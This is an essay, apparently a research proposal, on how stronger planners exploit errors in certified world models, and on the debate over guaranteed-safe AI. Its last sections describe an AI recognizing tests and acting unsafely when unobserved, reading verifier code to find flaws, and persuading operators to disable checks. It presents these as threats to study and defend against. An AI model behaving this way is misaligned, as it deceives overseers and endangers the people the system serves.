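Some planners subtract a penalty for violations from the predicted return instead of enforcing a limit. Such a penalty would spoil the experiment, because the planner could accept more risk for more return even if its model were perfect. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) shows how hard such penalties are to tune. In one test, a forbidden disk blocked the direct route to a goal. The planner cut through the disk in all 20 runs with penalty weights from 0.05 to 2, but with a weight of 5 it reached the goal in only 2 of 20.

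A strict limit has a different drawback, which is that a weak search may find no useful plan that passes. In a block-pushing task in the same paper, a planner that put its constraints first could do the task with 1,200 samples per round, but with 300 it often satisfied the constraints without completing the task. In the proposed experiment, the robot stays where it is when no plan passes, and the experimenter reports how often this happens because a planner that mostly stood still would otherwise look safe.

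The limit should apply to the probability of any violation during a run, because the average number of violating steps can be the same even when that probability differs greatly. For example, a robot that spends 50 steps in a hazard in one run out of 1,000 has the same average as a robot that spends one step in a hazard in each of 50 runs out of 1,000, but the second robot is 50 times as likely to enter a hazard during a run.

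### A million plans

Suppose a planner can draw from 1,000,000 plans, of which 10,000 are unsafe. Each unsafe plan has a higher return than any safe one because it takes a shortcut. The verifier accepts all 990,000 safe plans and 10 unsafe ones. This is a good verifier, since it catches 99.9% of the unsafe plans, and only about 1 in 99,000 of the plans it accepts is unsafe.

As with the wet floor, a planner that picks the highest-return plan from n random accepted ones makes an unsafe choice whenever at least one of them is unsafe:

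P(unsafe choice) = 1 − (1 − 10/990,010)ⁿ

| Accepted plans compared (n) | d | Chance of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 64% |

An experimenter who stopped at n = 1,000 would see a small risk that seemed to grow slowly. A straight line in d through the results for n = 1 and n = 1,000 predicts a 1.3% chance of an unsafe choice at n = 100,000, about a fiftieth of the true figure. If the experimenter ran 100 searches at n = 1,000, there is a 36% chance that none would produce an unsafe choice. Even if 300 searches produced none, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 63% chance of an unsafe choice at n = 100,000.

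*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) calls this situation the hidden-mode regime: a rare kind of case is missing from a small test but present in a large deployment. If a share f of cases is of the rare kind, a test of m cases misses it and a deployment of N cases includes it with probability

(1 − f)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − f)ᴺ]

For the million plans, with m = 1,000 and N = 100,000, this is 63%.

Strong search is also an efficient way to find the verifier's mistakes. An experimenter who executed accepted plans at random would need about 297,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing an unsafe one. Three searches at n = 100,000 give the same chance with three executed plans. The searches need 300,000 evaluations in the world model, but these usually take far fewer resources than gold evaluations.

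#### Why the choice by return matters

If the planner picked an accepted plan at random, the chance of an unsafe choice would stay at 0.001% however many plans it drew. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies a similar case, in which language models write programs until one passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass, and further attempts cannot lower the chance that a passing program is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling. With a certified planner that maximizes return, the chance of an unsafe choice can rise as it draws more plans, because it favours the wrongly accepted plans.

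The share of unsafe plans among the accepted ones also depends on the task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses verifiers by their acceptance rates for correct and wrong candidates. If p is the share of plans that are safe, and the verifier accepts safe plans at rate τ and unsafe ones at rate f, then

unsafe share of accepted plans = f(1 − p) / [τp + f(1 − p)]

In the example, p = 0.99, τ = 1 and f = 0.001. On a harder task where only 1% of a million plans were safe, the same verifier would accept 10,000 safe plans and 990 unsafe ones, so 9% of accepted plans would be unsafe. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematical reasoning, where answers that passed were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts. The share of accepted plans that are unsafe on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to the share on hard ones.

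Huang and colleagues define a false-safe rate, the share of certified plans that are unsafe on the real system. For the million plans, this rate is 0.001% among all accepted plans but 64% among the plans chosen at n = 100,000, so the experiment should measure it on the chosen plans.

### The robot and its two evaluators

The easier task in the convexification study would make a good testbed. It comes from Safety-Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated safety tasks. The area measures 3 × 3 m and contains eight circular hazards, each 20 cm in radius. The robot has only two controls, forward force and turning, so a planner can search thoroughly. The simulator's physics engine can serve as the gold evaluator. The experimenter should remove the one movable object in the area, because collisions make motion hard to bound.

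Small random pushes act on the robot at every step, drawn from the same distribution in both evaluators. The risk of a plan is then the probability that the robot enters a hazard while carrying it out. In each run, the planner makes one plan in the world model and the robot executes all of it in the physics engine. The planner doesn't replan, because replanning can hide failures.

#### A model with a true error bound

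The world model starts as a neural network trained on recorded runs. Whenever its predicted next state is further than δ from the engine's, the software moves the prediction towards the engine's until the distance is exactly δ. This guarantees the uniform error bound but leaves smaller errors unchanged, so the planner can still exploit them. The engine helps to build the proxy, much as the gold model labelled the training data in the 2022 experiment, but the planner receives only the proxy's predictions.

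Errors accumulate over a plan, so the verifier needs a safety margin that grows with time. Suppose that two robots a distance e apart, with the same action and the same random push, are at most L·e apart one step later. If e is the gap between the predicted and real states at one step, it is at most L·e + δ at the next. Starting from zero, the gap after t steps is therefore at most

margin = δ · (Lᵗ − 1) / (L − 1)

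The verifier simulates the plan under many sequences of random pushes. Certified risk is the share of sequences in which the predicted path comes within the margin of a hazard. If the robot enters a hazard in the engine, its predicted path under the same pushes must have come within the margin, so that run already counts toward certified risk. Gold risk therefore can't exceed certified risk under the same pushes.

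The laboratory would have to prove a value of L from the robot's equations of motion. With L = 1.05, chosen for illustration, the final margins are:

| Error cap δ | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 6 mm | 17 mm | 33 mm |
| 1 mm | 13 mm | 33 mm | 66 mm |
| 2 mm | 25 mm | 66 mm | 133 mm |
| 4 mm | 50 mm | 132 mm | 266 mm |

Across these four accuracy levels and three horizons, the margin ranges from one that hardly matters to one wider than a hazard's radius, at which point the verifier will probably reject most plans. The margin depends heavily on L. With L = 1.5 and an error cap of 1 mm, it would be 11 cm after 10 steps and 6.6 m after 20, which is more than the width of the area.

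#### A model with only an average bound

For each δ, the laboratory also trains an uncapped network whose average error on held-out runs equals δ. The verifier treats this average as a cap, a mistake people could easily make with a learned model. Everything else stays the same.

If the capped model shows clear excess risk, the software or the proof contains a mistake. The uncapped model shows how much protection an average bound loses as the search intensifies. Both certificates use the same number, so any difference between the curves comes from what that number means in each certificate.

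The laboratory should measure error in the robot's position, speed and heading, because a low error in predicted reward would be a weak basis for a safety margin. Wang and colleagues point out that a model's internal state can be good enough to predict reward yet lack a variable needed to choose between safe actions.

### Planners and runs

The experiment uses best-of-n, CEM and gradient search, which cover the main ways of searching for a plan. Each planner runs at six strengths. Best-of-n compares from 1 to 100,000 accepted plans, increasing tenfold each time. For CEM, the laboratory varies the number of rounds and the samples per round, and for gradient search, the number of steps and starting plans. It plots the results for all three planners against predicted return, so that they share an axis. It also plots the best-of-n results against d, which has an exact formula for that planner.

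Best-of-n doesn't require a certificate for every plan. The verifier can check plans in descending order of predicted return and stop at the first that passes, which is the plan the planner would have chosen after checking them all. The search size n is then the number of plans drawn, including those that would fail.

Gao and colleagues saved further work by estimating the results for many values of n from one large sample. Suppose the sample contains N accepted plans, sorted from the lowest to the highest predicted return. If someone drew n of them at random, plan number i would be the best of the n with probability

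C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The average of the plans' gold results, weighted by these probabilities, estimates the result for best-of-n. It uses the data better than a separate search for each n, but it can't reveal a danger missing from the sample. If none of the N plans is unsafe, the estimated risk is zero for every n.

Four accuracy levels, two kinds of bound, three planners, three horizons and six strengths make 432 combinations. Each gets 3,000 runs, which is enough to limit the risk of failure to about 1 in 1,000 if none fails. In total, the robot executes 1.3 million plans, or about 26 million steps in the physics engine. Searching for the plans is likely to take more compute than executing them. In the convexification study, six rounds of 131,072 ten-step plans took 1.43 seconds on part of one data-centre chip. The capped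 model would be slower because it calls the physics engine for every predicted step.

Every combination should use the same hazard layouts, starting positions and random pushes, so that the experimenter can compare two planners on the same problem. This removes much of the noise caused by differences in layout difficulty. The convexification study also gave its planners matching layouts.

### Controls

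#### Planning in the gold evaluator

Each planner also searches with the physics engine as its world model. This makes the model error zero, so any remaining excess risk has another cause. Bakshi and Bose's comparison with the true reward worked the same way.

One likely cause is chance error in the verifier's estimates. Suppose it tests each plan on 1,000 random sequences of pushes and allows at most two violations. A plan with a true risk of 10 violations per 1,000 sequences will pass about once in 370 attempts. If the search covers thousands of such plans with high returns, it will select one that passed by luck. The verifier can reduce this effect by testing the chosen plan again with new pushes. To isolate the world model's contribution, the experimenter subtracts this control's excess risk from the main experiment's excess risk at the same search strength.

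These runs use the gold evaluator to choose plans, so their results must stay separate from the main curves.

#### Plans at equal distance, without selection for return

A harder search selects more strongly for predicted return and also moves the planner further from its usual behaviour. To separate the two effects, the experimenter replaces predicted return with an irrelevant score, such as how much the plan turns left, and picks the best of n accepted plans by that score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling depends only on n, so these plans are exactly as far from the reference policy as plans chosen by predicted return with the same n.

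If excess risk rises just as much when the planner selects plans by an irrelevant score, unfamiliar behaviour is enough to explain the rise. If it rises only when the planner selects for return, the planner is finding errors that make plans look good. The experimenter should try several irrelevant scores, because any one of them could happen to favour a dangerous route.

#### A planted error

One control tests whether the planners can find an error when there is one. After the experimenter sets an upper bound on the world model's error, they make steering half as effective in one narrow strip of the area but leave the model unchanged, so the certificate is now false. The strip should lie on an attractive shortcut and be sized so that about 1 in 1,000 accepted plans is unsafe.

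If those plans always have the highest returns, best-of-n will choose an unsafe plan 10% of the time at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. If a planner fails to find the strip even at its highest strength, its flat curves elsewhere aren't evidence of safety, because they may only reflect a poor search. In a second version, the strip lies on a detour, so a harder search should avoid it more reliably.

Huang and colleagues also tested their certifier with a false limit on how quickly the model's error could change, set about 32 times too low. The available observations were consistent with this limit, and in the noise-free case the certifier approved a plan that hit an obstacle. When the researchers halved the limit again, the certifier's consistency check detected the contradiction in only 9 of 140 conditions.

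The error should be in the robot's predicted motion. According to *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, errors in predicted motion can lead to violations, while errors in the predicted safety margin can make a planner too cautious.

#### A second gold evaluator

A second, independently written physics engine scores the same chosen plans. The first engine defines the correct outcomes in the simulated experiment, even where the two disagree. But if excess risk rises in one engine and stays flat in the other, the result may depend on a peculiarity of one engine, such as how it calculates friction. The laboratory should report both curves and avoid adjusting either engine to make them agree.

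### Predicting strong search from weak search

Before running any search with more than 1,000 candidates, the laboratory should publish its predictions for searches with 10,000 and 100,000. The 2022 formula for best-of-n sampling passed a similar test. Such a test matters even more for a certified planner, because an operator may later run the planner with far more computing power than the inspectors had.

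If the danger comes from a few wrongly accepted plans that outrank all the others, weak search contains the information needed for the prediction. Let q be the chance of an unsafe choice at some n. A search k times as long is equivalent to k separate searches, and it makes an unsafe choice if any of them would:

q(kn) = 1 − [1 − q(n)]ᵏ

With q = 1% at n = 1,000, the formula gives 10% at 10,000 and about 63% at 100,000. The precision of these estimates depends on the number of searches. If 30 of 3,000 searches at n = 1,000 end in an unsafe choice, the 95% range for n = 100,000 is roughly 49% to 76%. With 3 out of 300, the rate is the same but the range is 19% to 95%, too wide to be a useful prediction.

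When no search has failed yet, the experimenter can extrapolate from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does something similar for language models, fitting a line to the ten worst queries in a small test to estimate how likely the worst query in a large deployment is to produce a harmful answer. For the robot, the experimenter could fit the ten smallest distances to a hazard at each search strength and estimate the strength at which the distance will reach zero.

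This method assumes that the worst cases in the large search continue the trend of those in the small one. That assumption fails in the million-plan example. The 10 dangerous plans may have nothing in common with the near misses among the safe ones, in which case a smooth trend would not predict them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also acknowledges that a small test may not capture the extreme cases.

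The laboratory should therefore publish one prediction from each method, with its range, and state in advance what would count as a failure. If both predictions fail, inspectors would have to test planners at full strength, because results from weak search would not be reliable enough to extrapolate from.

### Four curves and their causes

An imperfect proxy can produce curves other than the familiar hump. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the true reward must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as optimization increases. For a safety limit, the most useful shapes to distinguish are flat, steadily rising, humped and threshold curves of excess risk.

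The table gives excess violations per 1,000 runs for invented examples of the first three. The million-plan example is a threshold curve.

| n | d | Flat | Steadily rising | Humped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1 | 2.5 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1 | 3.2 | 572 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1 | 3.9 | 368 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 1 | 4.4 | 0.05 |

#### Flat

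In the flat example, 1 in 1,000 accepted plans is unsafe, but these plans look no better or worse than the rest, so a longer search doesn't favour them and the risk stays the same. A constant error also produces a flat curve because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, it leaves the ranking unchanged. But a constant error can still break a safety limit. If the model underestimates every plan's risk by 1 per 1,000, the true risk exceeds the estimate by 1 per 1,000 at every strength.

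The capped model should give a flat curve at or below zero. It may lie well below zero, because the safety margin allows for the worst case at every step. The distance below zero measures how much caution the certificate adds, and the rejected plans show what is lost through that caution.

#### Steadily rising

A steady rise would come from small errors spread over all plans. The model might, for example, slightly underestimate the stopping distance at higher speeds. Faster plans then look better and are a little more dangerous than certified, so every increase in search strength adds some risk. In the table, predicted returns follow a normal distribution, and each standard deviation of predicted return adds 1 violation per 1,000. The curve is then close to a straight line in d, and violation rates under weak search predict those under strong search well.

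#### Humped

Excess risk can rise and then fall if the unsafe plans look better than most safe plans but worse than the best of them. In the table, 1 accepted plan in 10,000 is safe and has the highest return, while 1 in 1,000 is unsafe and ranks just below. A medium search usually finds an unsafe plan but misses the better safe ones. A long search also finds those and selects one of them.

Results on this curve get worse before they improve, the reverse of the 2022 hump. Each planner needs testing at several intermediate strengths, because testing only the weakest and strongest would miss this pattern. It also means that running a planner with a smaller budget than the certified one would not always be safe, though an operator might assume it is.

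#### Threshold

A threshold curve stays close to zero until the search is long enough to reach a small set of wrongly accepted plans, then climbs steeply. If these plans make up a share f of all accepted plans and each has a higher return than any of the others, the chance of choosing an unsafe plan reaches one half at about n = 0.69/f, which is about 69,000 for the million plans.

Threshold curves are also the main reason to test several levels of accuracy. If a better model shrinks the pocket to a tenth of its size, the halfway point moves from 69,000 plans to 690,000, but only from 3.2 to 3.5 on the scale of d. The better model only postpones the failure, but a laboratory that tested both models only up to n = 10,000 could wrongly conclude that the better one prevents it.

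Other causes could produce a similar jump. A gradient search may suddenly leave the region where its model is accurate, or a planner may discover a new kind of behaviour at a certain strength. Gao and colleagues suggest that deliberate manipulation of the proxy might also cause abrupt changes. The planted error shows whether the planners can find a pocket of known size, but it can't show that no smaller pocket exists.

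## What the results could prove about guaranteed-safe AI

Suppose a laboratory has run the experiment and drawn its curves. Sceptics of certified world models might argue from a rising curve:

1. As planners get stronger, gold risk rises above certified risk.
2. The gold evaluator is right about the plans behind the rise.
3. The planners chose those plans because of errors in the world model.
4. Large world models have errors of the same kind.
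5. So optimization pressure defeats safety guarantees based on world models.

Supporters might argue from a flat one:

1. Gold risk stays within the limit at every planner strength tested.
2. The gold evaluator would have registered any extra harm.
3. The planners were strong enough to find the model's errors.
4. The curve stays flat for the planners that people will use outside the laboratory.
5. Large world models have no worse errors than the model in the test.
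6. So guarantees based on world models hold.

Both conclusions are too strong, but a weaker version of each is defensible.

### What a breach refutes

A defender of certificates can reply to the sceptic that no planner can violate a valid uniform bound. A violation therefore shows that an assumption behind the certificate was false. Perhaps the model's error exceeded the bound somewhere, or the verifier had a bug.

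This answer is right, so the sceptic can conclude only that this certificate rested on a false assumption and that planners of this strength found plans that exploit it. This is still useful, because random testing is far too slow to check a tight bound, whereas a planner that exploits a false assumption leads engineers directly to it. In the hospital, a long search would pick the wet passage, a trial run would reveal the longer braking distance, and someone would inspect the floor.

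In the proposed testbed, a breach of the capped model's certificate would only indicate a bug, so a sceptic would have to rely on the uncapped network. But treating that network's average error as a cap is a mistake, whatever the curves look like.

The gold evaluator's own errors are unlikely to cause a rise, because the planner can't select for them. They could still matter if stronger planners reach situations that the gold simulator handles badly, so the worst plans are worth repeating in a second engine or on a real robot.

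A breach also has to be too large to be explained by chance. The protocol has 432 combinations with 3,000 runs each. If the true risk in every combination were exactly at a limit of 2 per 1,000, the average combination would have six violations, but about four of the 432 would have 13 or more. Only about one experiment in 40 would have any combination with 18 or more. The laboratory should either require at least 18 violations before declaring a breach or run the suspicious combinations again.

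### Proofs about models and claims about the world

Some critics expect the assumptions to be false in almost every case that matters. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, answers several of them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). One of them, Andrew Dickson, argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software had no internal bugs, but nobody proved anything about the landing on Mars, and a short circuit could still have ruined it.

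Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If it does, the prediction is true, and the safety proof may need nothing more. Dickson also considers the need for complete data on the starting conditions an obstacle, but such a model doesn't require it. Dickson would accept formal models as a source of rough estimates but objects to the promise of certainty. Ammann calls this a false choice because a proof can also bound a probability, for example by showing that a component has at most a 1% chance of getting hotter than 15 °C.

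Ammann is right that simplification alone doesn't invalidate a model, since every sound model simplifies. But a proof inside the model can't establish that the temperature stays below 50 in the actual machine. Someone has to establish that separately, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that step. The adapted experiment tests that step using the plans most likely to expose a mistake.

A comment on Ammann's post, apparently by Zac Hatfield-Dodds judging from the replies, is harsher. The commenter, who had been offered co-authorship of the original paper, calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be informative, and says he would love to see a demonstration project.

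Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, replies in the same thread that engineers can design systems with verification in mind. Chip designers already follow rules that strongly guarantee how their circuits behave. For a machine that synthesizes DNA, he suggests that a biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted sequences. A gatekeeper, a simple checker between the AI and the machine, would only have to block everything else. The world model in this design doesn't have to include biology, so a planner has no biological errors to exploit. However, the design still relies on the board's knowledge of biology to get every sequence on the list right.

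The testbed can't settle this dispute. Its capped model has a valid bound because the software queries the same physics engine that later scores the plans. Nobody can query the real world for every state and action, so the testbed relies on an assumption that Hatfield-Dodds doubts. A fairer demonstration would use a physical robot. One team would derive the error bound from measurements and the laws of motion, and a second team would then search for plans that violate it in real trials.

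### Guarantees that allow too little

A certificate can also be true and useless. Suppose the hospital's engineers, having been caught out once, widen their assumptions about the blind corner. The highest speed at which the robot can still stop in time is √(2μgs), where s is the distance to the person:

| What the model allows for | Highest certifiable speed |
|---|---|
| Dry floor (μ = 0.6), person 50 cm ahead | 2.4 m/s |
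| Wet floor (μ = 0.2), person 50 cm ahead | 1.4 m/s |
| Icy floor (μ = 0.05), person 50 cm ahead | 0.7 m/s |
| Icy floor, person 10 cm ahead | 0.3 m/s |
| Person at any distance | 0 m/s |

Each row's bound is harder to refute than the one above it. No planner can violate the last bound, but under it no patient gets any medicine. Its gold curve would be perfectly flat and would not show this failure, so the laboratory should report the share of useful plans that the verifier accepts next to every curve.

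For more complicated systems, the useful middle rows may not exist. A commenter on the forum announcement of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues gives the example of an AI that writes software. Some of its code might exploit a zero-day, a security flaw that the defenders don't yet know about. Even a very cautious world model has to distinguish such code from harmless code, or the verifier could never let any code run. The commenter thinks this probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

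A second commenter replies that the model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, for the outputs the AI may produce. The first doubts that this makes the task easier, because those variables can depend on anything else in the world. The second gives examples where it does. Cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it, and engineers can prove a bridge will survive a given earthquake without modelling the climate. A specification such as "the AI will never communicate outside this trusted channel" might be similar.

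Both are right about their own examples. A rule about a channel concerns a few wires and programs that engineers can inspect, while a rule that released code must do no harm concerns every computer the code might reach. The cases that are hard to certify are therefore also the ones where a strong planner has the most room to find errors.

Ammann accepts much of this. The post describes guaranteed-safe methods as best suited to well-understood domains without chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and poorly suited to chatbots. It also gives an example of a cautious check that would still be useful. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins helps it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, but much else would pass.

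Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general reason for hope. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and if such an AI can exist, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument shows at most that an accurate model could exist somewhere, perhaps inside the AI. People would still need a model they can read and check, and the zero-day objection is about how hard that model would be to build.

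### Monitoring and a safe fallback

Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI want to pair the world model with a runtime monitor that switches to a more conservative controller when sensor readings diverge from the model's predictions. The system could then stay safe even if the model is inaccurate, provided the monitor detects the divergence early enough and the fallback controller works.

Unlike the warning scores that did so badly in the tests by Tian and colleagues, a monitor can check the model's predictions against real observations. The scores used only the predictions, which the planner had chosen because they looked good. On the Wall task, where the agent moved twice as far as the model predicted, a comparison after the first few actions would probably have exposed the error.

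In the hospital, the monitor helps only if it detects the error while the robot can still recover. Suppose the robot enters the wet passage at 2 m/s and a person steps out half a metre ahead. The monitor detects almost at once that the brakes are too weak, but the robot still hits the person at about 1.4 m/s. If the robot instead tests its brakes on the wet floor before the corner, it needs only 0.52 m to slow from 2 m/s to the safe speed of 1.4 m/s.

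Ammann points to the black-box simplex architecture, which builds this condition into the verification. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler baseline controller stands by. The verifier checks only that, over the next two steps or so, the system will stay where the baseline controller could still bring it back to safety, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is safe for the whole task. If the check fails, the baseline controller takes over.

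This would also help with bounds that are too loose to use. In the testbed, with an error cap δ of 1 mm and L = 1.05, the safety margin grows to 66 mm over 30 steps. Over two steps it is δ(1 + L), or about 2 mm, and an accurate new observation resets it. Even with L = 1.5, where the margin for 20 steps was wider than the whole area, the two-step margin is only 2.5 mm. Dickson objects that guarantees may cover only short periods, but that matters much less if a short period is enough to reach safety.

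The baseline controller needs a correct model too. If its calculations also assume μ = 0.6, they will show that a robot approaching the wet corner at 2 m/s can still stop. Dalrymple and colleagues address this in their self-driving car example by giving the backup system its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The hospital's backup should therefore always assume the floor is wet, even though the main planner doesn't. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

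A guarantee holds only if the world model is sound, and a runtime monitor checks whether it is. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far when he calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless" if anyone believed they had a guarantee. But he does identify monitoring as a source of safety when the model is wrong. The laboratory should draw each curve twice, once with the monitor and fallback off and once with them on. If the curve is flat only when they are on, they are keeping the system safe and need the most testing.

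### How far a flat curve reaches

The supporter's argument depends more on an independent gold evaluator than the sceptic's does, because an error that the world model and the gold evaluator share can hide a rise in the curve but can't easily create one. So a flat curve is only as convincing as the evidence that the gold evaluator covers the relevant hazards.

It also matters how the planners compare with those that operators will run later. For best-of-n search, the possible increase in risk has a limit, whatever the shape of the curve. Split a search that is k times as long into k searches of the original length. The overall winner also wins its own part, so the long search can end in harm only if at least one of the k winners would cause harm. If q(n) is the probability of harm after a search of length n, then

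q(kn) ≤ 1 − [1 − q(n)]ᵏ

For a threshold curve, where the few unsafe plans outrank all the others, the two sides are equal. For every other curve, the right-hand side is a ceiling. Suppose that 3,000 runs at n = 100,000 end without a violation, which limits the risk at that length to about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence:

| Search length in use | Highest risk that the test leaves open |
|---|---|
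| 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1% |
| 10 million | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 63% |

Under the hospital's limit of 2 per 1,000, this test would cover searches up to twice as long as those in the laboratory. An operator with ten times the computing power would need new tests or a valid bound. The ceiling also assumes that the longer search draws plans from the same source. CEM and gradient search have no comparable ceiling, because each round changes which plans they try next.

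Generalizing the result to other world models is even harder. The testbed robot has two controls and eight fixed hazards, while a large model may have to represent people, weather and software. Results differed a lot even among the small, similar models that Tian and colleagues tested. If a laboratory picked ten certified models at random from a larger group and all ten gave flat curves, up to 26% of the group could still fail, at 95% confidence. This bound would not apply to large models, because they would be outside the group.

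The same gap weakens the sceptic's case. A rise in a small network trained on a few thousand runs may occur because the network lacks data that a larger model would have. That result would justify testing large models in the same way, but wouldn't show that they fail.

### When the planner can study the verifier

Best-of-n, CEM and gradient search use no information about the certificate, so they find a flaw only if their samples or gradients happen to lead there. Gao and colleagues thought that their 2022 language models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has since reported frontier models cheating on its evaluation tasks. Cheating on a task is different from exploiting a world model, but both let a system score well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

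Smooth curves from simple planners may not predict the risk from a system that can read the world model's code. In a random search, the chance of finding a flaw depends on the share of plans that exploit it, so the risk grows with n, the number of plans sampled, at a rate an experimenter can estimate. A system that reads the code might find that friction is a constant, infer that the model ignores wet floors, and write a plan that relies on a wet floor. It would need only one attempt, however rare such plans are. A slightly weaker system might miss the flaw, so the risk could jump from one system to the next without rising gradually first. The laboratory could check for this by adding a language model to its planners, giving it the verifier's code, and seeing whether it finds the planted error much faster than the others.

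A capable system might also recognize that it is being tested and act to subvert the evaluation. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that empirical testing can hardly rule this out. Suppose a robot takes the wet passage, with its 50 collisions per 1,000 deliveries, only when it judges that nobody is testing it, and it recognizes 98% of tests. The tests would then record 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.98 collisions per 1,000 deliveries, just under the hospital's limit of 2.

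The best argument for seeking proofs is that a valid uniform bound would still hold against a system like this. Omohundro expects powerful AIs to find and exploit every vulnerability, and concludes that any approach that works against them must use formal methods. However, the bound covers only the actions in the model, and persuading an operator to switch off the verifier would be outside it. Ammann also limits how capable a system the proposal is meant for, excluding those that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

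Designers can also give the planner less to optimize. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that the optimization pressure stops once it does. In the adapted experiment, the pressure comes from the planner continuing to maximize return after it has met the safety limit. Ammann goes further and would have the AI prove that its solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it at most one bit of influence. A looser version would limit the AI's choice among solutions. Ammann proposes this as a defense against hidden messages, but it would also work against overoptimization.

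Suppose a trusted program draws n certified plans at random, and the AI may only pick one of them. However clever or hostile the AI is, it can pick an unsafe plan only if the program has drawn one, and the probability of that is at most n times the share of certified plans that are unsafe. In the million-plan example, 10 of the 990,010 accepted plans are unsafe. A list of 64 plans, or six bits of choice, keeps the risk below 0.07%, while a list of 1,024 raises the upper bound to about 1%. But 64 random plans may not include a good one. If only one random plan in 100,000 gets every choice right, fewer than one in 1,500 lists will contain such a plan.
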